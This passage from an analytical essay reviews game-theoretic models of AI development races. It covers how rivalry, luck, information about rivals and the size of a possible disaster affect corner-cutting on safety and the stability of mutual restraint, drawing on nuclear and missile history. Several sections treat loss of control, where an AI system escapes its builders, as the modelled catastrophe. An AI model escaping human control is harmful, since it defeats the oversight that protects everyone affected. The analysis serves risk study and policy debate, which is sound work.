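The last two rows of the table show an exception. With e = 0.5, μ = 5 and private knowledge, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams but only 1.3 per cent with five. In a race of two, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, and the chance that both are below that level is 9 per cent. In a race of five, teams cut corners below 3, but the chance that all five are below that level is only 7.8 per cent. The winner is also likely to be closer to the level at which it would take every precaution. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk, because the top two of five teams tend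 to be closer together than the only two.

In most newer models, competition still lowers safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. Any lab's system can cause the disaster, so with three equal labs, one that slows down removes only part of the danger it faces and gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's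 estimate of 75 per cent, so only the direction of change is informative. In a variant where every additional lab brings its own hazard, each lab may race less hard as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

### A single choice and a certain winner

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady rate regardless of what the firms do, so they choose only their speed, not how to divide effort between speed and safety. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced system is ahead of that knowledge. If the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high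 levels racing no longer is one. Each firm has to expect that its rival will speed up if it does, which gives it a reason to hold back that is missing from the 2013 model. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

Competitors who face each other repeatedly can still choose unsafe development. In the July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices came partly from a taste for risk, but also from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The participants faced nothing like a real disaster, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive pressure than about how people weigh extinction.

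*To regulate or not (2019)* also models a race over many rounds, in which careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety, so it is more like an ordinary industrial accident.

Firms can also choose when to release a system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but that they sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiment. Waiting for this reason makes sense only if the firm would survive the rival's failure.

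Luck plays no part in the 2013 model, because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability that depends on the difference in scores and on a "decisiveness" parameter, m. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 50. A lower m makes luck matter more, so cutting corners gains a team less, and as m approaches zero every team chooses complete safety. The 2013 results are therefore towards the pessimistic end of the range.

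Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident of success, and the Americans were spending heavily on building a bomb. The war had also spread by then, which could explain the change just as well.

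Finally, the 2013 model counts only the winner's precautions. If a losing team can also cause a disaster, for example during a failed test, each team's precautions partly protect the others, so each team has less reason to take them. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, giving the loser's precautions as much weight as the winner's raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent when there are two teams, e = 1, μ = 1, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities.

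### The price of safety

In the model, precautions always slow a team down by exactly the amount of safety they provide. The general idea has some support in the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, which states that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

But customers may also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment (2026)* models an AI provider that sells access to other firms. Those firms bear some of the costs when the system fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that their customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to protect against a loss of control, which no customer has experienced and which would also harm people who never bought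 the product.

If safety became easier to achieve, teams could use part of the improvement to go faster, which would offset some of the reduction in risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs don't change their speed. But the labs respond by racing harder, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent.

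### Teams that misjudge the danger

In the 2013 model, every team knows exactly how safe its system is, but real developers have to guess. A team that wrongly thinks a few precautions are enough will put less effort into safety, score higher and win more often. The winner would then tend to be a team that had underestimated the danger, and the true risk would probably be higher than the risk calculated from the model's formulas.

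Later models have relaxed this assumption less than the others. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, teams are uncertain about who is ahead but know how much risk a given level of safety leaves. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of disaster as known and leave differing beliefs about it to future work.

### How bad the disaster can be

At full enmity, a disaster is exactly as bad as a rival's victory. Lower enmity can represent a disaster whose harm exceeds the value of winning, although Roussel and colleagues present this feature of their model as a departure. Putting their payoffs on the 2013 scale gives an enmity of e = W/(1 + C), where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from disaster. This rescaling does not affect any team's choice. A disaster nine times as bad as winning is good corresponds to an enmity of at most 0.1. The substantive changes in their model are that teams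 choose between racing and pausing, and that luck plays a different role.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their 2013 model excludes enmity above 1. A team with enmity that high would rather see a rival's system escape control than the rival succeed.

It also excludes the possibility that nobody builds. In the earlier example of two teams, V is 10, D is 90 and L is 0, so e = 0.1; here μ is 1. Alone, either team would refuse any risk above 10 per cent. If each knows only its own capability, the average risk in the race is 39 per cent and each team has an expected payoff of about −32, although both would get 0 if neither built. If capabilities are public, the average risk is just under 10 per cent and the expected payoff is about −4. Both teams take every precaution and expect to gain, by 5 each, only when neither knows any capability, including its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues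 find a similar result in larger markets, where firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

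## How leads, lags and knowledge of rivals change the risk taken

Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states that, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, can wait, learn and catch up before they deploy a risky technology. The model is intended for military uses of AI, but it also fits a loss of control. The 2022 text is a preliminary working draft.

### A race in which states can wait

Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period it can wait or deploy a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. At the end of the period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version, which it barely understands, or the level-1 version, which it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the level-1 version, which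 it barely understands.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to win. If the two states deploy different versions in the same period, the more powerful one gets the first chance to succeed or fail. Winning is worth 0, disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity, as in the 2013 model. Disaster is always worse than losing, because e is below 1. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the one with the lowest risk, so their results describe the best case.

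Suppose that deploying the most powerful version a state can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and deploying one level below that has a 1 per cent chance. A state has a 1 per cent chance of learning enough to move up each period. Stafford and colleagues use these values for one of their charts. Suppose also that an attempt with the level-1 version ends the race 14 per cent of the time, whether by victory or disaster, and that an attempt with the level-2 version does so 25 per cent of the time. The model then gives these risks of disaster over the whole race:

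| Enmity (e) | What a laggard at level 1 does | Risk if the other state is at level 2 | Risk if both are at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose, which is worth −0.9 to it. If it deploys and the attempt ends the race, it has 11 chances in 14 of disaster and three of victory, which average about −0.79, so deploying is better than waiting. At an enmity of 0.5, losing is worth only −0.5, so the laggard waits.

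If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the level-1 version with a 1 per cent risk of disaster instead of 11 per cent. It also has an even chance of winning, so it no longer needs to take the larger risk. At low enmity, two equal states do not take even the 1 per cent risk. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. An attempt has a 14 per cent chance of ending the race, which would remove that expected loss, and a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster. It is worthwhile only if 0.14 × e/2 is more than 0.01, so e must be above about 0.14.

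### When a wider lead is safer

Stafford and colleagues distinguish between moderately and highly adversarial rivals. If the rivals are moderately adversarial, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. The difference in risk is negligible in the table because the leader deploys the safer version in either case, but it can be larger if the leader also holds back. If the rivals are highly adversarial, a laggard with a usable technology gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up.

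High enmity alone does not make a laggard gamble. If attempts with the level-1 version ended the race only 11.5 per cent of the time, a laggard would have almost no chance of a safe win. It would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the overall risk would be about 8 per cent instead of 41. A wider lead therefore makes the world safer if it leaves the laggard with no realistic chance of winning, but more dangerous if it turns an equal into a hostile laggard that can still hope to win by cutting corners on safety.

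A third country could help the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since lower enmity never raises the risk in their model. In practice, an outsider who misjudged the gap could also push the race into its most dangerous range.

A leader facing a reckless laggard may deploy a riskier version of its own system to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, but the main results still hold.

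In other models, the leader has more reason for restraint. Roussel and colleagues find a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always goes at full speed. The leader stops a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, because in this model only the most advanced system can cause a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a less advanced system can cause one too. Whether a large lead is safe therefore depends partly on whether the follower's less advanced system could escape control.

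*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that a lead may also give an actor more time to respond to a rival, because the rival must first catch up.

There is some experimental evidence that actors who are behind take more risks, but it is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 players could make an unsafe choice to move forward 1.5 steps instead of one, and those who were behind did so more often. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The opponent's previous move predicted unsafe choices better than being behind did. Unsafe players also endangered only their own payoffs.

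### Safer technology can bring more danger

Making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states may then deploy a version they would otherwise have held back. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 22 per cent risk of disaster, both states wait, and the risk over the whole race is about 4 per cent. If safety research cuts the risk from deployment to 15 per cent, both states deploy immediately and the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent. Further safety improvements would then reduce it.

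A partial safety advance can encourage extra risk-taking, though this is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may deploy their most powerful systems regardless. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing such an advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking. That advice is hard to follow because nobody can observe the threshold at which a government would change its mind.

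### Decisiveness

So far each state has known how advanced its rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when it does not. In their version of the 2013 race, which adds luck, a state with a lead of k in score (capability minus safety) wins with probability:

1/(1 + exp(−mk))

Here m is decisiveness, or how reliably a better score turns into victory.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. So a race to scale up existing AI systems is more decisive than one that depends on an unknown breakthrough. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be higher when states are more confident of rapid progress.

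### What happens when rivals learn each other's capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as the 2013 model: states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both. With capability spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, as in their main comparison, the equations give roughly these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | Neither capability known | Only own known | Both known |
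|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The figures for public knowledge are averages over very different races. Suppose that m is 5 and both states learn that they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. As in the 2013 model, cutting stops paying when the gain, here es × mε/4, equals the loss, ε/2. Hence:

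s = 2/(me)

When m is 5 and e is 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.44 and the risk of disaster is 56 per cent.

If the two states learn that one of them leads by 1 in capability, the leader chooses complete safety and still wins 84 per cent of the time. The laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.34 but seldom wins, so the overall risk is 10 per cent. Revealing capabilities therefore lowers the risk when the states turn out to be far apart and raises it when they are close.

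Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger on average. Equal rivals cut their safety from 0.44 to 0.22 when m rises from 5 to 10. States that know only their own capability respond less, because a strong state cannot tell whether its rival is close and a weak one was already taking risks. With these settings, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. At an m of 6, a state with a lead of 0.5 in score wins 95 per cent of the time.

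Armstrong and colleagues based their warning about information on a model in which the higher score always wins, which makes a close rival as threatening as possible. When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, even between bitter enemies. In both models, states are safest when they do not know even their own capability, but a developer that tests its systems cannot easily avoid knowing. The gap between public and private knowledge in the table is at most about five percentage points, so the choice between them matters less than decisiveness.

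### The German bomb and other misjudged rivals

The best-known race against an overestimated rival is the Allies' effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, but in 1947 *Newsweek* reported him as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. By 1944 the American programme was using 0.4 per cent of national output. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about German progress is part of why the American government put speed ahead of safety, although Edward Teller had privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests.

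In the model, when m is 5 and enmity is 0.9, a state that knows it has a lead of 1 takes every precaution, so its own system poses no risk of disaster. If the same state wrongly believes its rival is equally capable, it chooses a safety level of 0.44, which gives its system a 56 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

The German case supports only part of this account. The overestimate of the German programme helped to start the American one and speed it up, but it did not make the atmosphere more likely to ignite. It was not the only motive either, since the Americans tested the bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. By then, a correct estimate of the German programme would probably not have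 stopped the work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a second example from the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the Americans would accept that they were far behind and give up. Instead, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the Americans, who by then had 40, learned that the Soviet Union had four.

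Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after discovering that it had overestimated the Soviet missile force. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully either side developed them.

Underestimating a rival can also make an actor less hurried. Before the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme low priority, partly because his government underrated Soviet progress. After the launch he made it urgent, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which public evidence of a close rival set off a race.

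### Publishing estimates of a rival's progress

A published estimate of a rival's position reaches everyone, including that rival. If it shows that the two sides are nearly level in a decisive race, both have a reason to cut safety, but the leader can slow down if it learns that its fear of the rival was exaggerated. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early in a race, when luck matters a great deal, and more secrecy in its final stages.

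Their advice needs qualifying in light of Stafford and colleagues' model. News of a wide gap may reassure the leader but show a hostile laggard that it will lose unless it gambles. A laggard too weak to win would give up, while a more capable one might deploy immediately. An agency deciding whether to publish would therefore need to judge how hostile the laggard is and what its current technology could achieve, as well as how wide the gap is.

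Estimates of rivals' progress can also change how decisive states believe cutting corners to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may raise the risk by persuading states that cutting corners will win the race. A forecast that a rival is two years from success could have the same effect even if it is right about the rival's current position, so a responsible forecaster would also publish the range of uncertainty.

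The risk firms take also depends on how quickly they learn that a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Fast enough news can make stopping stable. But if the firms trust each other only moderately, a smaller increase in speed can make matters worse, because each waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

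None of these models covers the usual situation, in which a government has a rough estimate of its rival's progress that may be wrong and can choose whom to tell. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider pacts in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard that gives up a dangerous technology. A government that finds a hostile rival far behind can tell its own developers that they have time to be careful without telling the rival that it is losing.

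## When the size of the disaster makes mutual restraint stable

Suppose two rivals have agreed not to build, and each believes the other is keeping its word. Either could still start again in secret. The agreement will hold without enforcement only if starting again would leave whichever rival did so worse off, and that depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

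An actor whose rival holds back faces the same trade-off as an actor without a rival, so it gains from building only if the risk that its own system destroys it, q, is below the break-even probability, q*. When q is above q* for both sides, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rests on this condition. In the essay's model, the two sides have equal chances if both build, and only the winner's system can cause the disaster. A rival's safe win hurts the loser as much as it helps the winner, so L is −V. If V is 10, L is −10 and D is 90, then q* is 10 per cent and one side's payoffs are:

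| What happens | Payoff if q is 5% | Payoff if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, each side does better by building whatever its rival does. It expects 5 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival builds. Both sides therefore build, although both would prefer that neither did, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, a side that builds alone expects to lose 10, so it holds back if its rival does. It still prefers to build if the rival builds, because −18 is better than −26. Holding back together and racing together are now both equilibria, which makes the game a stag hunt.

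The value of a safe loss, L, does not affect where this change happens, because neither side loses to the other if both hold back, and a side that builds alone can only win or cause a disaster. Lowering L from −10 to −40 makes the last two rows of the table worse but does not change the first two. A government that dreads a rival's victory may therefore still have no reason to break a mutual pause.

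This is the essay's answer to Hunter Ash, who wrote that the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. That figure would be about right if disaster were only as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough. The same formula can also support Ash's view, because for someone who accepted Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma at almost any risk.

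If losing is less bad than winning is good, there may be no dilemma when the risk is low. With L at 0 in the example, each side expects to gain when both build, as long as q is below 5.3 per cent. Both then prefer racing together to holding back together, which is called "deadlock".

The essay uses the same own-system risk, q, whether or not the rival is racing. But a builder whose rival has stopped has more time for precautions. If q is 20 per cent in a race but 5 per cent without that pressure, building alone is worth 5 and each side has a reason to cheat. Safety research can have a similar effect. If it lowers q from 20 to 8 per cent, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though both sides would still lose 7.2 by racing. Roussel and colleagues expect something like this in a race that unfolds over time, where states pause only until they value getting ahead more than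 further safety.

### When AGI arrives whatever the countries do

Abraham and colleagues study a weaker kind of restraint. Exactly one of their two countries will develop AGI, so a country that keeps to the baseline pace may still get there first. The first country receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Both countries pay the cost c when AGI arrives if either has accelerated. The first country's expected payoffs are:

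| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| First country: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| First country: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) and the loss is c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game (or stag hunt) if it is smaller.

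Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 60, or 12.

| What happens | Payoff if c is 5 | Payoff if c is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 67 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 55 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 53 | 43 |

Mutual restraint is unstable when c is 5, because a country gains 7 by accelerating alone, but it is stable when c is 15, because the country would lose 3. Acceleration would produce a c of 15 if it made a disaster five percentage points more likely and that disaster reduced each country's payoff by 300.

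Here the fear of losing does matter. If the second country to develop AGI received only 10, the gain from accelerating would rise from 12 to 18, and a c of 15 would no longer prevent a race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, somebody wins even if both countries go slowly, and each wants to be the winner, whereas restraint in the essay means that nobody builds and so nobody loses. An agreement to slow down is therefore more fragile between bitter enemies, but the stability of a complete ban does not depend on how much they fear each other.

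Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on all of these numbers. They also leave out a possibility they acknowledge, that rapid development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, slowing the faster country down and reducing the gain from accelerating.

### Many rounds, interim returns and punishment

A second version of the model lets the race run for many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with a fixed probability. Until it does, each country earns an interim return from the AI it already has. If both countries commit to one pace for the whole race, restraint is stable when:

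(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < N(r − f)

Here N is the average number of rounds that pass before AGI arrives, r is a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and f is its return when it accelerates alone. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI each round, N is 9. With c at 5, restraint is stable only if the baseline pace earns at least 0.78 more per round than accelerating alone. With c at 15, it is stable even if accelerating alone earns up to 0.33 more per round.

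Abraham and colleagues say that higher returns from developing AI at the baseline pace would help countries cooperate. But a company that sells access to its models will usually earn more by releasing better ones sooner, so in practice the returns earned before AGI probably discourage restraint. These returns matter most when AGI is far away.

Restraint is much easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other has done. Abraham and colleagues analyse a "grim trigger", in which both countries accelerate permanently once either does. If interim returns are the same at every pace, a country that cheats has an advantage for only one round. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in that round, its expected gain falls from 12 to 1.2. It still incurs c in full, because whenever AGI arrives, it will come from an accelerated race, so even a c of 5 is more than enough to make restraint stable.

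Whether restraint is stable depends on how quickly the other country notices cheating. On the same assumptions, a c of 5 supports restraint if cheating is noticed within five rounds, but not if it takes six. In the model, a country loses its advantage as soon as its rival accelerates too. If a few rounds of secret work produced a lasting lead, cheating would be more attractive.

Root (2026) is less optimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND analysis of the United States and China. In Root's model, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium of a single round is for each country to sabotage the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" based on AGI breakthroughs. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear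 once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. In both analyses, a large enough shared risk can make restraint worthwhile.

### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues add differences in capability and luck. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, and one that pauses has a safety level of 1, but pausing slows a state as much as a capability deficit of 0.15 would. The chance of winning follows the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with 1/σ in place of decisiveness, m. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty and describe it as partly doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one state always wins in their formula, so σ in effect measures how much luck affects which state wins.

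Each state has two thresholds for the ratio D/V. Above the first it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the second it will pause even if its rival races. If ℓ is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and W is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes all), the thresholds are:

- to pause if the rival pauses: D/V = Wℓ(1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ))/(1 − s) − 1
- to pause even if the rival races: D/V = sWℓ(exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

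Here s is the safety level of a state that races.

Consider equal rivals, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. A state that races against one that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Writing d for D/V, one state's payoffs in units of V are:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.6949 − 0.1226d |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15d |
| Only the rival races | 0.1824 − 0.1226d |

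The first two rows are equal when d is about 1.6, and the last two when d is about 8.9. So if disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds "Preemption", "Trust" and "Safe Harmony".

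These thresholds change a good deal with the assumptions, as the following figures for equal rivals show:

| σ | W | Risk if racing | Will pause if the rival pauses, above | Will pause even if the rival races, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 15% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 15% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers a racer's chance of beating a pauser from 82 to 68 per cent. A state then gains less by racing and risks less by pausing, so both thresholds fall. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers both. Reducing the risk of disaster from 15 to 5 per cent moves them in opposite directions. Because racing is less dangerous, a state must think disaster worse before it will join a mutual pause. The threshold for pausing alone falls, because in this model a safer racer is also slower, and a state that pauses alone gives up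 less of its chance to win.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which experts disagree widely. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The 15 per cent figure is a reasonable illustration, but the model requires the additional risk created by racing, which that figure does not measure.

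A capability gap can remove the need for trust. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and one state leads by 0.2. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the frontrunner still wins 62 per cent of the time. Once D/V passes about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. Between 1.4 and 3.6 the laggard still races, which is the "Subversion" case. Above 3.6 the laggard pauses too, because it knows the frontrunner will pause anyway. With the same W and σ, the Trust world disappears once the lead passes about 0.13.

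### A pause that one side can still win

The low thresholds in this model depend on defining a pause as a slow, careful race that one state still wins. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning, so mutual pausing is worth 0.5.

Under a real ban, no state would win, and a state that cheated would face no competition. The threshold would depend on how much the states valued a world without superintelligence. If each considered it halfway between winning and losing, D/V would have to be above 2.3 for the ban to be stable, compared with 1.6 for the pause. If each considered it no better than losing, the ratio would have to be above 5.7.

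The second threshold is even more sensitive to this definition. When a state pauses against a racing rival, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely, which reduces the overall risk of disaster from 15 to 12.3 per cent. If the disaster is bad enough, that reduction is worth pausing for. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, the risk would stay at 15 per cent, and no disaster would be bad enough to make a state pause alone. The figure of 8.9 therefore supports careful development in the face of a reckless rival, but does not support dropping out.

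Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a disaster is rising, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (signed by 28 countries) and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It also does not separate the cost of a disaster, D, from its probability, q. People may worry more about AI because they think a disaster is more likely, without thinking it would be any worse. Either change would favour restraint, but the model treats q as fixed.

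### The Manhattan Trap

The models discussed so far take the size of the danger as given. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing already implies that the danger is great. Their title refers to proposals for an American AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended one in November 2024.

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two premises that they attribute to advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions from these premises.

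An AI race could start a war before anyone finished building a system. If China believed that an American system would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might fail to notice what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety. The United States would also lose its lead if China could steal the technology, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

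The premises also make loss of control worse and more likely. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. To provide a decisive advantage, its abilities would probably have to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would leave researchers equally little time to find ways to control it.

Finally, a controlled system might destroy the political order it was supposed to protect. Whoever commanded it would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreign enemies, and could use that advantage to seize power. American advocates of racing often want to defend liberal democracy, so this risk makes a safe win less valuable to them. It may not make a safe win less valuable to a leader who expects to be in command.

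Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build if it believed the other would not. This follows from their second premise, because a state that cares only about survival gains nothing from winning if nobody threatens it. V is then zero, which makes q* zero, so any risk makes mutual restraint stable. But some advocates want more than security. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A state with that ambition has a positive V and may accept some risk to win.

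The argument is also weaker against governments that race for economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman do not oppose competition for general technological leadership, and they accept that AI might give nobody a decisive military advantage if it spread gradually through the economy. Both the war they fear and the crushing defeat that is supposed to justify racing would then be less likely.

### How much trust restraint requires

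Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because the incentive to break out would be too strong. Above q*, the threshold for stable mutual restraint, this is wrong for an actor that trusts its rival to hold back. It may still be right for an actor that lacks that trust, because the best reply to a racing rival in a stag hunt is to race. Even a stable agreement is therefore hard to reach if neither side believes the other will keep it.

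The models can show how much trust is enough. In the essay's model, let t be the probability that the rival holds back. If q is 20 per cent and L is −10, holding back saves an actor 10 when the rival also holds back and costs it 8 when the rival builds. It should hold back if 10t is more than 8(1 − t), or t is above 44 per cent. With V still at 10 and D at 90, the trust required at other values is:

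| Own-system risk (q) | L = 0 | L = −10 | L = −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 67% |
| 40% | 9% | 17% | 33% |

Just above the break-even probability of 10 per cent, an actor needs to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back too. The certainty required falls steeply as the risk rises. Fear of losing cannot make a mutual pause unstable between actors that fully trust each other, but it can make less trusting actors unwilling to risk pausing. In Abraham and colleagues' one-round example with c at 15, a country needs to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will keep to the baseline.

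Katzke and Futerman are more confident. In their illustration of a "trust dilemma", each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to one that defects alone, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever its rival does. If these two numbers are swapped to match their description, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do so.

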